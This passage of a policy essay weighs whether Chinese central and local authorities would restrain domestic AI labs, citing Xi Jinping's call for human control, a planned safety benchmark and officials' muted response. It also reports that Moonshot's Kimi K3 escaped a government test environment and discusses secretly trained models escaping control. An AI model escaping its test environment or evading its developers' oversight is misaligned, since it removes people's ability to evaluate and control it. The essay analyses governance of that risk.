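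Local governments have a sharper conflict of interest, and some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose a city's investment fund owns 3% of a laboratory worth $20 billion, and cancelling a dangerous model would cut the laboratory's value by a fifth. The whole loss is $4 billion, and the city's share of it is $120 million. If the model went wrong, a city with 1% of the country's people would suffer perhaps 1% of the harm. Comparing only its own costs, the city would want the model stopped when:

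0.01 × expected harm > $120 million, so expected harm > $12 billion

A national government that counted everyone's losses would want the model stopped once the expected harm exceeded $4 billion. If the expected harm were between $4 billion and $12 billion, Beijing would want to stop the model but the city would want to keep it. Counting the jobs and tax revenue the city would lose widens this gap.

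A city's support for a firm may matter less to whether Beijing acts than to when it finds out. Central bodies were behind every action in the table, from the science ministry's order to BGI in 2015 to the CAC's investigation in 2026. A city's wishes don't seem to count for much once a matter reaches Beijing, but local officials can delay it getting there.

Rivalry with the United States makes Chinese officials lenient about what Chinese companies build but strict about what they let Americans acquire. MERICS reports that the CAC eased its planned rules on generative AI in the summer of 2023, probably to support Chinese developers against foreign competition. That revision added the exemption for unreleased models, so the rivalry may have helped create the largest gap in the rules. The rivalry also led Beijing to force Meta to give up Manus.

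Officials might therefore respond firmly to a laboratory that published a powerful model against orders, because they could see it as giving technology away. A laboratory that trained the same model in secret and kept it in Hangzhou would strengthen China's position, at least until something went wrong. Anyone worried about an AI system escaping human control would find the second laboratory at least as alarming.

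Prestige also makes Beijing reluctant to act against leading AI firms. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the quality of the latest Chinese models supports Beijing's ambition to set the rules for AI worldwide. Publicly punishing the maker of one of those models would undercut that ambition. It could also help by showing other countries that Beijing enforces its rules at home, but there is no sign yet that Beijing sees it that way.

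The rivalry also affects how officials hear warnings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Global Times is more combative than the government and doesn't always speak for it. But the suggestion was understandably unwelcome coming from the leading company, especially as Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories of copying its models that same month.

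### Xi Jinping's call for human control and the response to Kimi K3

The best evidence that safety might override these interests is a speech by Xi Jinping. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its risks, The Straits Times reports. Until then, loss of control had appeared mainly in non-binding technical frameworks. Xi's statement carries more weight because officials throughout the system can cite it, and because he can apparently stop a company himself. If the reporting on Ant is right, he stopped the largest share sale in history two days before it was due.

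But the sentence is very general. It sets no limit that a laboratory could exceed and requires no agency to act. In the same speech Xi said AI should become "a mighty force" for human well-being, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), so a ministry that wanted to promote the industry could quote him as easily as one that wanted to restrain it. Tegmark would take the speech as a sign that China's leaders understand the threat to themselves. It is at least consistent with his view and is more than Zhang's argument would lead one to expect, though no company has yet lost anything because of it.

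Officials' plans for testing AI models suggest more familiar priorities. Four days before the conference opened, an institute under the industry ministry invited companies to help build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will test for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Some of these tests would be useful against a dangerous model, particularly those that check whether users can prompt a model to bypass its safeguards. None of the six headings is about whether a model could escape its developers' control or help someone attack a power grid.

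A small test of Xi's words came within weeks, when a US security company reported in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3, like several American models before it, had escaped a test environment built by the British government's AI Security Institute (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026).

No Chinese regulator is known to have responded in public. After American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models to build Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and praised Chinese AI companies for their "gratifying successes", in CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced AI models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, but he was referring to two American models, Anthropic's Mythos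 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, The Straits Times reports.

That same month the CAC called in Moonshot's staff for questioning, which is known to have covered user data. Within about six weeks of the test, one part of the government had defended the company against Washington and another was investigating it, but neither did so because of what the company's model could do.

Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that it planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company might have acted on its own, to reassure customers or avoid trouble with Washington, or a regulator might have asked it to. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. Once the parameters are published, other people can try to restore the ability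 through further training.

Moonshot had broken no known Chinese rule, since none forbids publishing a model that is good at hacking. Officials' silence was therefore not a refusal to enforce the law, but it suggests they were not alarmed enough to make an example of the company anyway, as they did with Ant when its lending worried them.

Even on that narrower point it is fairly weak evidence, because Chinese regulators often work in private. The public learned of the CAC's questions to Moonshot only because people with knowledge of the matter talked to reporters, and of BGI's penalty only after three years. Suppose that regulators who took the Kimi K3 report seriously would have handled it out of sight 60% of the time, that regulators who didn't would certainly have said nothing, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. Then:

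P(took it seriously, given public silence) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The lack of published action lowers the probability that the state would act against firms it favours from 50% to about 38%. If the state handled 90% of such cases privately, the probability would fall only to 47%. A published order requiring Moonshot to withhold a model's parameters because of what the model could do would be far more informative, and would be the first such order in China.
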